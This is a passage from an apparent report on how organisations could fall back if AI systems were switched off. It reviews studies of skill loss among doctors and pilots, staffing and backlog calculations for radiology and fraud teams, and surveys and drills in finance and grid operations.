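The Treasury market kept working because the attack disabled only one firm, and that firm's customers could turn to others. Some traders linked the attack to weak demand at an auction of 30-year Treasury bonds the next day, but investors may have stayed away for other reasons.

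### What an AI shutdown would share with these cases

Of the problems in these cases, the loss of buyers and sellers applies most directly to an AI shutdown, and its effect would depend heavily on timing. On a quiet day, with some rule-based programs still quoting, trading might continue at somewhat worse prices, like a stronger version of what happened in Canada. If the AI stopped while a large fund was selling, the market could behave more as it did in 2010 and might take longer to recover.

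Switching off AI would also create manual queues, though smaller ones than the ION outage did. Staff would have to review the trades and payments that AI normally sorts, but they would have working screens and complete records, which ION's customers lacked.

Firms would also need to reconcile their positions after a trading AI is switched off, because an AI that stops mid-order can leave a firm unsure what it owns. Knight Capital was similarly unsure in 2012, when its staff could not quickly tell where the positions in the account had come from.

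Switching off AI would not cause matching and settlement failures like those at Tokyo, CME and ICBC, because those functions run on conventional software. It could cause them only if an exchange or clearing house had made that software dependent on AI.

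## Studies of how well people work after AI is removed

Almost every fallback depends on people who can still do the work without AI. Researchers have started to test whether they can by measuring how people perform after AI is removed. Most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, and the studies disagree.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that designers automate what they can and leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Operators then spend most of their time watching a machine that works, and have to take over when it fails. They need manual skill to steady the process and knowledge to find the fault, but they have had little practice at either. They may therefore need more training than they did before automation.

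Bainbridge cited research on people changing a setting in an industrial process. Experienced operators made few adjustments and brought the output smoothly to its new level, while inexperienced operators overshot in both directions. A grid operator balancing by telephone could make the same mistake by ordering 130 MW, seeing no immediate change and ordering more before the first plants had responded.

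People may perform badly after an AI shutdown for several reasons. An experienced radiologist may have lost a skill through lack of use, while a new radiologist who has always worked with AI may never have learned it. Either may also have stopped paying close attention while the AI was running. Practice should restore a lost skill faster than training can teach it for the first time. Lapses of attention matter most in the first minutes after a shutdown and during silent degradation, when nobody knows they need to take over.

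### Colonoscopies in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. For a separate trial, the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in about the three months before and after its introduction. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, when doctors were still getting used to the system.

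The same 19 doctors worked in both periods. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. Before they began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. In colonoscopies done without it after that, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4%. The difference is 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

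The odds of finding an adenoma, meaning the number of examinations that found one divided by the number that did not, were 226 ÷ 569 = 0.40 before the AI was introduced and 145 ÷ 503 = 0.29 afterwards, a ratio of 0.73. After the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, and for differences between individual doctors, the ratio was 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). These patient characteristics therefore do not explain the fall.

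The detection rate fell at all four centres, and only four of the 19 doctors improved. However, much of the drop came from a few doctors, so the result is less secure than would be expected with 1,443 patients. The rate for the five women fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the missing detections. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

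### The dispute over the Polish result

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, pointed out that the number of examinations nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI, so doctors might have been tired or rushed. Budzyń and colleagues accept that the increase could have affected the result. They attribute most of it to Poland's suspension of its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. If these patients filled appointments previously used for screening, the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than the study's count of examinations, but the patients may have differed from those examined earlier.

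The researchers reply that the later group contained more men and more sedated patients, which would normally raise detection. But the later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 rather than 62, which would lower detection. The model split age into only two groups, at 60, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients, so the model could have missed relevant differences.

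Critics also doubt that the doctors lost skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises objections published in the same journal, including the lack of data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their inspection. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and the number of advanced adenomas did not change. If the doctors got worse, they probably missed mainly the less dangerous growths.

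Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they found before they had it, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. This is also puzzling, because a useful AI should have raised the rate. Perhaps the doctors had become less careful even with the AI running, or perhaps a change in patients lowered detection both with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues draw a different lesson, that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI if the doctors in the comparison group have already become worse at working without it.

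Osmani questioned whether such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might instead have changed their habits. A letter to the journal by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, similarly suggests that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts. A change of habit would be better news for a hospital facing a shutdown, because people can usually change a habit faster than they can relearn a skill. In a reply printed with the letter, the Polish team said that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that trials should now test whether the effect is real.

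### Trials in Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial came closer to imitating a shutdown. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study. The trial measured how often doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. (Polyps are growths in the bowel, and adenomas are one type.)

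| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped only the less experienced doctors. Neither group's detection rate after AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before AI. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That interval corresponds to a final detection rate of roughly 23% to 31%. It excludes a lasting loss as large as the Polish study's estimated odds ratio of 0.69, but does not rule out a smaller one. The comparison is imperfect because the Polish study counted adenomas of any size.

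The less experienced doctors are harder to judge. They were still learning, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The study also had no comparison group that never used AI.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling might last only while doctors keep using AI for some of their work, as in Poland, and fade after it is gone. If so, results would be worst soon after a shutdown, and the trial could easily have missed the dip. The experienced doctors' examinations after AI was removed took place, on average, about four months later than those with AI, so a few bad days at the start would have had little effect on the overall rate.

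Results from Japan fit this explanation less well. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by Taishi Okumura and colleagues, followed a hospital that put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms from 2021 to 2023. Its doctors therefore alternated between working with and without AI, much as the Polish doctors did. The researchers matched 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 similar ones without it. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve, and the others showed no significant change.

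This is reassuring because the study lasted three years and, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), included 53 doctors. But the doctors might have improved with time anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the study covered only one centre and had developers of the AI among its authors.

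Together, the colonoscopy studies suggest that a large, permanent loss of skill after a few months of AI use is unlikely. They are much less informative about temporary loss, or about doctors who have used AI for every examination for ten years. There is even less evidence on other kinds of imaging. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review for sonographers, who carry out ultrasound scans, reports no direct evidence of deskilling in their profession.

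### People who learn with AI

A trainee who learns with AI could become dependent on it or learn from it. One favourable result, also from Poland, comes from *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), which compared three doctors trained with AI and three trained without it. All six then worked without AI, and the researchers examined the first 1,000 colonoscopies each of them did. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, although many of the time records were missing. The AI's frequent alerts may have taught them to look more carefully.

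This result is less precise than the sample of 6,000 patients suggests, because the comparison is between two groups of three doctors, and one unusually careful doctor could account for much of the difference. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, an analysis of five randomised trials, found that AI helped trainees and less experienced doctors while it was on. It identifies how they perform later without AI as the priority question for research.

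Surgical trainees have also kept what they learned from AI. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees practised robotic suturing on kidneys outside the body while AI showed them the path an expert's instruments would take. In a final test without the guidance, they did better than a comparison group on six main measures. The trainees still had to make the movements themselves while the AI was teaching them, whereas software that reads scans can do the whole task for the user.

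People do worse afterwards when AI has supplied the answer. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a randomised trial by Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The gap was particularly large on questions about finding errors, the skill people would need most if the AI failed.

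School students showed a similar pattern. According to *The enrichment paradox* (2026), students who practised mathematics with unrestricted GPT-4 in four 90-minute sessions then scored 17% lower in exams without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), however, cites an experiment in which people performed better with AI and no worse after it was removed. Most of these experiments lasted hours or days, so they are better evidence of how people learn than of what a nurse or trader would remember after years on the job.

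### Attention while the AI is running

Doctors may look less carefully when they expect AI to help. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy with AI, and another in which mammogram readers found fewer cancers when they expected AI support. In a letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov warn that doctors may wait for the AI's marks instead of searching the bowel systematically.

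*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on doctors who use AI. In one experiment, readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In another study, the AI's errors misled even doctors trained to use AI. Sánchez rates the evidence of lost skill as only a "signal", meaning that it comes from a single study or from designs that other factors could distort.

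Announcing a shutdown should largely solve the problem of inattention, because doctors will know they can't rely on the AI to catch what they miss. The problem would remain if a system failed without warning, as FirstEnergy's alarm program did in 2003.

### Grid operators and airline pilots

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) recommends substantial investment in simulator training, exercises and operator experience for critical infrastructure that uses AI. The recommendation is based on research about crises and automation, and the paper reports no test of operators working after AI was removed. NERC's training standard, PER-005, already requires some control rooms to use simulators or similar technology to train operators for emergencies. A utility could run the same exercises with its AI forecasts and alarm sorting switched off, and compare the results with those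 from a normal session.

Aviation has better measurements, because airlines have used autopilots for decades and can test pilots in realistic simulators. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising failed instruments.

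This suggests that a grid operator who has relied on AI may still remember how to telephone a power plant or open a breaker, but may struggle to decide which plant or breaker to choose. Most of the operator's job is making such decisions, so the results for the skills on which the pilots did worse are more relevant.

Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann tested 126 airline pilots on a manual approach in a simulator and reported in 2016 that recent practice and training affected their flying more than the time since flight school. If the same is true of grid operators, 20 years in the job would be weak evidence that an operator can balance the grid by hand today.

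The comparison with pilots has limits. Pilots still take off by hand and must regularly pass simulator tests, so they may keep their skills better than staff who never work without AI. Autopilots also follow fixed rules that pilots study in training, so a pilot may understand what the machine was doing better than an operator understands a learned model. But flying by hand requires continuous fine movements, whereas grid operators usually have minutes to think and colleagues to ask.

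### Accountants who lost their software

Scientific American also describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, and colleagues. A group of accountants had used the same automated system, which was not AI, for more than a decade. By the time they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

These accountants are a reasonable model for staff who reconcile trades or check payments, because that work also consists of routine steps that software can hide from the people responsible for it. The case is a poor guide to trading, where people have to react to moving prices. Neither this case nor the experiments above included traders or clearing-house staff. A firm could partly fill this gap by having its traders work through a recorded market day without AI and measuring how many orders they complete and at what prices.

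### Ways to keep skills

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI off. The colonoscopy studies tested this idea by accident. In the months after the AI was introduced, the Polish doctors did 47% of their examinations without it, far more than a practice scheme would probably require, but their unaided detection still fell. The Japanese doctors also split their work between rooms with and without AI, and their unaided detection did not fall. If the Polish decline was genuine, spending time working without AI is not enough to prevent it.

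Practice might work better with feedback. A doctor who misses an adenoma normally never finds out, so hours of unaided work may teach little. In a simulator or on old scans with known answers, the doctor learns about each mistake immediately. Neither colonoscopy study tested this approach. Mori told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

Some experimental evidence suggests that forming one's own judgement before seeing the AI's may help people work without it later. In *Borrowed or kept?*, some participants in a writing task had to commit to a position before consulting AI, while others adopted the AI's output directly. Twenty minutes later, everyone had to reason without help. Those who had adopted the output did worse than people who had never used AI, but those who had started with their own position did not. The Royal College of Radiologists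 similarly advises trainees to form their own opinion of a scan first. The experiment covered only a single session, so it cannot show whether this habit protects a radiologist's skill for years.

This method could delay treatment in urgent cases. To limit the delay, a department could let the AI move a scan up the worklist but hide the location of a suspected bleed until the radiologist has recorded an opinion.

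Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, supports this. Participants who used AI performed better with it than they later did alone, so their assisted results overstated their own ability. Afterwards, they solved 3.42 puzzles a minute, compared with 3.86 for people who had never asked for help. The second result is weaker evidence of harm because participants chose whether to ask, and less skilled solvers may have asked more often.

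A hospital needs about 800 unaided examinations before introducing the AI and another 800 afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in adenoma detection from 28% to 22%. Many individual doctors would take years to reach that number. The hospital could check more quickly by testing each doctor on a set of recorded examinations with known answers, before introducing the AI and again every year.

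## Staffing calculations, surveys and drills

A fallback needs enough skilled people. A radiologist who reads scans well without AI still cannot read twice as many in a day, and few organisations have worked out how many more staff they would need.

### The basic calculation

Suppose AI removes a fraction *r* of the human work in a task, and the organisation has cut its staff to match or taken on enough extra work to fill their time. People now do only 1 − r of the work the task used to take, so going back requires

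labour without AI ÷ present labour = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

| Share of the work AI removed | Labour needed without AI |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times the present amount |
| 33.5% | 1.5 times |
| 44% | 1.8 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 95% | 20 times |

Raising automation from 80% to 95% of a task saves only another 15% of the original work, but it makes the fallback workload four times as large relative to the remaining staff. An organisation that has already automated most of a task should therefore think hard before automating the rest.

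The formula assumes that people work as fast as they did before AI was introduced. If lack of practice has slowed them to 90% of that speed, a multiple of 1.8 becomes 1.8 ÷ 0.9 = 2.0. Older software reduces the multiple. If AI had removed 80% of the work and a rules engine can do half of that, people have to do 60% of the original work instead of 20%. The organisation then needs three times its present staff, compared with five times without the rules engine.

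### Breast screening in Sweden

The best measurement of *r* in healthcare comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. The AI sent about 90% of examinations to one radiologist and the rest to two, which works out to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a cut of 45%. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports a measured cut of 44.3%, so returning to double reading for everyone would take about 1.8 times as many readings. The same review reports a cut of 33.5% in Denmark's national programme, where returning to double reading would take about 1.5 times as many.

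*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two methods. The main outcome was interval cancers, which appear after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that the AI method was not worse. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading, with the same rate of false alarms. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI reduced reading work by 44% and increased the number of cancers detected by 29%.

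A programme that lost this AI would therefore need more readers and would probably still find about seven fewer of every 100 cancers. The loss could be larger if radiologists had become less careful over years of using AI.

The multiple of 1.8 applies to readings, which are only part of a radiologist's work, so the number of radiologists needed would rise by less. The interim analysis that Sánchez describes covered 80,033 women, about half of whom had AI-supported screening. Double reading for those 40,000 women would have taken roughly 80,000 readings, so the AI saved about 35,000. At an assumed 50 readings an hour, that is around 700 hours, less than half of one person's working year. A single clinic could probably find those hours by temporarily taking radiologists off other work, but patients would then wait longer for biopsies or other scans.

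It would be harder for a whole country, because breast radiologists are already scarce. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, an article on AI in breast imaging, says that the shortage makes double reading difficult to sustain in several countries. For radiology as a whole, the Royal College of Radiologists estimated that the UK had 29% fewer consultants than it needed in 2024, and projected a shortfall of 39% by 2029. At the 2024 level, the UK would need 1 ÷ 0.71 ≈ 1.4 times as many radiologists to meet demand by hand. A department that uses AI to fill this gap has no spare radiologists to fall back on in a shutdown, and it can't quickly recruit more because specialist training in the UK takes about five years.

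### A backlog of unread scans

When scans arrive faster than people can read them, the backlog grows every day and can take far longer to clear than the shutdown lasted. Suppose a radiology department receives 600 scans a day, seven days a week. AI has cut the reading time per scan by 20%, and staff using it can read up to 630 scans a day. Without it they can read 630 × 0.8 = 504, so the backlog grows by 96 scans a day and reaches 28 × 96 = 2,688 after four weeks.

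Radiologists would read the urgent scans first. If 150 of each day's scans are urgent, the staff have time for 354 of the 450 routine ones. A routine scan that arrives at the end of the fourth week waits 2,688 ÷ 354 = 7.6 days. Reading urgent scans first protects urgent patients if the requests identify them correctly, but it doesn't shorten the queue.

If the AI then comes back, the time to clear the backlog is

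clearing time = shutdown × (arrivals − capacity without AI) ÷ (capacity with AI − arrivals)

In this example, clearing the backlog takes 28 × 96 ÷ 30 ≈ 90 days. A four-week shutdown causes about three months of delays afterwards because, even with AI, the department has spare capacity for only 30 scans a day.

If the staff work 10% more throughout, they read 554 scans a day during the shutdown and 693 after it. The backlog then reaches only about 1,280 scans and clears in 14 days instead of 90. A department that could read exactly 600 scans a day with AI and offered no overtime would never clear its backlog.

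These figures assume that the number of requests stays the same. Doctors might order fewer scans if they knew results would be late, which would shorten the queue but might also delay some diagnoses.

### Fraud alerts and control-room shifts

Banks need a larger multiple of their usual staff and have less time. Suppose a bank's screening produces 10,000 fraud alerts a day, of which AI closes 80% and people review the other 2,000. If the AI stops, 8,000 alerts a day go unreviewed. After three days the backlog is 24,000 alerts, or 12 days' work for the whole team.

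Clearing that queue later would recover little money, so the reviewers would do better to ignore old alerts and start with the largest pending payments. If the largest 2,000 alerts each day account for 70% of the money at risk, the existing team can protect most of it. The remaining 8,000 customers a day face a delayed payment or a weaker check.

Most AI in control rooms is advisory and has not replaced anybody. But suppose a utility let AI take over a desk that operators had staffed around the clock to review outage reports. A year has 8,760 hours, and an operator might spend 1,700 at a desk after holidays, training and sick leave, so restoring the desk takes about five people. A control room with 25 operators at five other desks could cover it if they worked 20% longer, or 48 hours a week instead of 40. People can manage that for a few weeks, but tired operators make mistakes, and if the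 desk requires a NERC certificate, new recruits cannot relieve them until they pass the exam.

### Surveys of firms and utilities

Supervisors and trade groups mostly ask organisations how they use AI and whether they have fallback plans, but rarely how many people those plans would need.

The newest large survey of financial firms is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), which the Bank of England and the FCA published jointly on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms replied and 105 completed the full questionnaire. Eighty-six percent of firms used AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, although the regulators caution that the surveys differed in scope and in who answered.

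Of the 105 firms, 80% had deployed AI agents, which are programs that can carry out several steps toward a goal. About two firms (2%) had agents that could start and complete actions with little human involvement. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. This is encouraging for fallback, because people still make those decisions or at least approve them. But the figures leave out conventional trading algorithms and fraud models, which have acted without human approval for years.

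The figures on suppliers are less encouraging. Outside companies now provide, and could withdraw, 53% of the AI systems that firms consider highly important, up from 35% in 2024. The three largest cloud and computing providers account for 79% of firms' reported relationships with such providers. Only about half of the firms that completed the full survey said they continuously monitor their AI, and the others could easily miss silent degradation.

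Firms may also struggle to estimate *r* for themselves. In the previous edition of the Bank of England's survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used.

The most relevant official exercise for the grid is an inquiry into utilities' use of AI by New York's Public Service Commission, which has no findings so far. Utility Dive described the inquiry as an audit and quoted a warning about "growing dependency" in its headline. Utilities must list every use of AI and disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with accepted standards for managing AI. They must report twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The regulators' concerns include "functional brittleness", the risk that a system will fail when conditions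 change.

New York utilities have already described using AI to predict outages, search drone images for overgrown trees, and find spare grid capacity for large new customers. People can do all of this work more slowly, so losing the AI would probably not interrupt supply. The inventories may reveal more serious dependencies. They would be much more useful if the commission also asked how each utility would do the work without AI, who would do it, and when those people last tried.

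Surveys of plans for other failures suggest that a firm's written plan may not cover a long outage. In 2023 the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), an American trade group, ran an exercise on losing a critical supplier. SIFMA (2024) reported that 75% of participants had experienced such a loss. It also found that 98% of firms had response and recovery plans for their critical suppliers, but only 80% said their plans could handle an outage of 24 hours or more. Fable 5 was unavailable for much longer than that, 19 days. Participants had chosen to join the exercise, so firms that stayed away may be less prepared.

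Hospitals gave similar answers when the US health department's inspector general surveyed 400 of them for a 2016 report. Almost all had a written plan for losing their electronic records, but only about two-thirds said the plan met all four HIPAA requirements that the inspector general reviewed. More than half had suffered an unplanned outage, and about a quarter of those said the outage had delayed patient care. The report is ten years old and covers the loss of electronic records rather than AI.

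### What drills have tested

Recent exercises have simulated hurricanes, cyberattacks and cloud failures. None of their published descriptions mentions switching off AI while other computers keep working.

SIFMA's latest exercise, Quantum Dawn VIII, took place on 4–6 November 2025 and drew about 1,000 people from more than 100 financial institutions, as well as public agencies and other organisations (SIFMA, 2026). SIFMA's *Cybersecurity Exercise* lists the events in the scenario as a category 5 hurricane, a cut transatlantic cable, a failure at an organisation such as an exchange or clearing house, and a state cyberattack that exploits a previously unknown flaw. The programme consisted of a tabletop exercise, discussions within firms and expert panels. Exercises like this show whether people know whom to call and who can make decisions, but they can't measure how many payments an analyst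 reviews in an hour without AI.

British exercises have come closer to simulating the loss of a shared supplier. SIMEX 24, a 2024 simulation, involved an infrastructure failure so severe that the whole financial sector had to shut down and restart, according to the Bank of England (2024). Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the industry simulated a disruption at a global cloud provider in October 2026. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes a longer, voluntary test, begun in April 2026, of the same kind of failure. Many AI models run on rented cloud computers, so a cloud failure would make them unavailable along with many other services. A firm could use these exercises to learn about the effects of losing AI if it recorded which of its problems came from the missing models.

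AI features more prominently in the next exercises British authorities have planned, but as a danger rather than as a tool that might become unavailable. An exercise in December 2026 will test how the authorities coordinate during several simultaneous incidents involving the most advanced AI. The Bank of England's 2027 stress test will also include such AI, mainly in connection with cyberattacks and the disruption they cause. A bank could do well in both with all its own AI systems running. The 2027 test would better meet the Treasury Committee's request for AI stress tests if it also required firms to work for a week with their models off.

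The Bank of England has reason to add that scenario. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, warns that AI is linking financial firms more closely through common technologies and providers. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that the bank is considering turmoil caused by AI as the subject of its next exercise on the whole financial system, but has not decided. The concerns it mentions include trading agents that all react to stress in the same way, which is almost the opposite of agents that disappear.

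NERC's security centre runs the grid's main drill, GridEx, every two years, and about 250 organisations took part in 2023. Its scenarios centre on cyber and physical attacks, so they disable more than an AI shutdown would. After the November 2025 drill, participants reported a need for better communications and contact lists, which would also apply in an AI shutdown. Each utility adapts the scenario to its own equipment, so a control room could add the loss of its AI forecasts and alarm sorting without waiting for NERC.

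Hospital downtime drills usually take away the electronic record, and hospitals seldom publish the results. A drill for AI would be simpler. A radiology department could hide the AI's marks for one morning, return to its old way of ordering the worklist, and count the scans each radiologist reads. If each read 20 in a session without AI and 25 with it, *r* would be 20%, and the department could replace the assumed figures in its backlog calculation with measured ones. To protect patients, one radiologist could keep access to the AI's results and step in if it had flagged something urgent.

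### Weighing the cost of a fallback

Keeping enough spare staff to replace AI completely is usually hard to justify. In the backlog example, the department needs 600 ÷ 504 = 1.19 times its present staff to keep up without AI. If it has 40 radiologists, it needs eight more, who would cost £1.2 million a year at an assumed £150,000 each, or £12 million over ten years. If the AI stopped for four weeks once in that decade, outside radiologists could read the 2,688 extra scans for about £160,000 at £60 each. Even at five times that price, the total would be about £800,000.

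The outside radiologists are the weak point in this comparison, because many hospitals might want them in the same week and their company may rely on the same AI. Overtime is more dependable because it uses the department's own staff. The 10% overtime in the example prevented more than half of the backlog, and a hospital could agree the terms with its staff beforehand.

Older software costs less than spare people, but a bank that keeps its old rules engine still has to pay for licences and updates, change the rules as fraud changes, and employ somebody who understands them. Knight Capital's dormant Power Peg function showed the danger of leaving old code in place without testing it. If the older program can do half of the AI's work, though, it reduces the staff needed from five times the present number to three, which will often be worth the expense.

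A second AI supplier is probably the cheapest protection against the most likely event, which is that a company retires or withdraws a model. The organisation pays mainly for testing and for any use of the second model. But one government order could cover both suppliers, and both may well depend on the same cloud provider because there are so few large ones.

Reduced service needs no extra money in advance, and sometimes no extra people. A breast-screening programme like MASAI's uses 1.1 readings per woman with AI. Single reading without AI uses one, so the same radiologists could still screen everybody. They would miss more cancers, though, and European guidelines recommend double reading to keep detection high. With double reading, the same staff could screen only about 55% of the women. In a short shutdown, delaying some women's screening is usually safer than single reading, but in a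 year-long shutdown the answer is less obvious. The clinicians who run the programme should decide which to use before a shutdown happens.

Staged reversion spreads the work out. If a supplier announces months ahead that it will retire a model, a department can move a tenth of its scans back to unaided reading each week, measure how staff cope, and stop taking on new work if the queue starts to grow. A sudden order leaves no time for this, but the organisation can still do the most important work first. Radiologists would start with suspected strokes, fraud reviewers with large outgoing payments, and grid engineers with the next day's demand forecast, while routine scans, small alerts and studies of new power plants waited. Somebody must have the authority to postpone the less urgent work on the first morning, or staff will try to do everything and urgent cases will be delayed.
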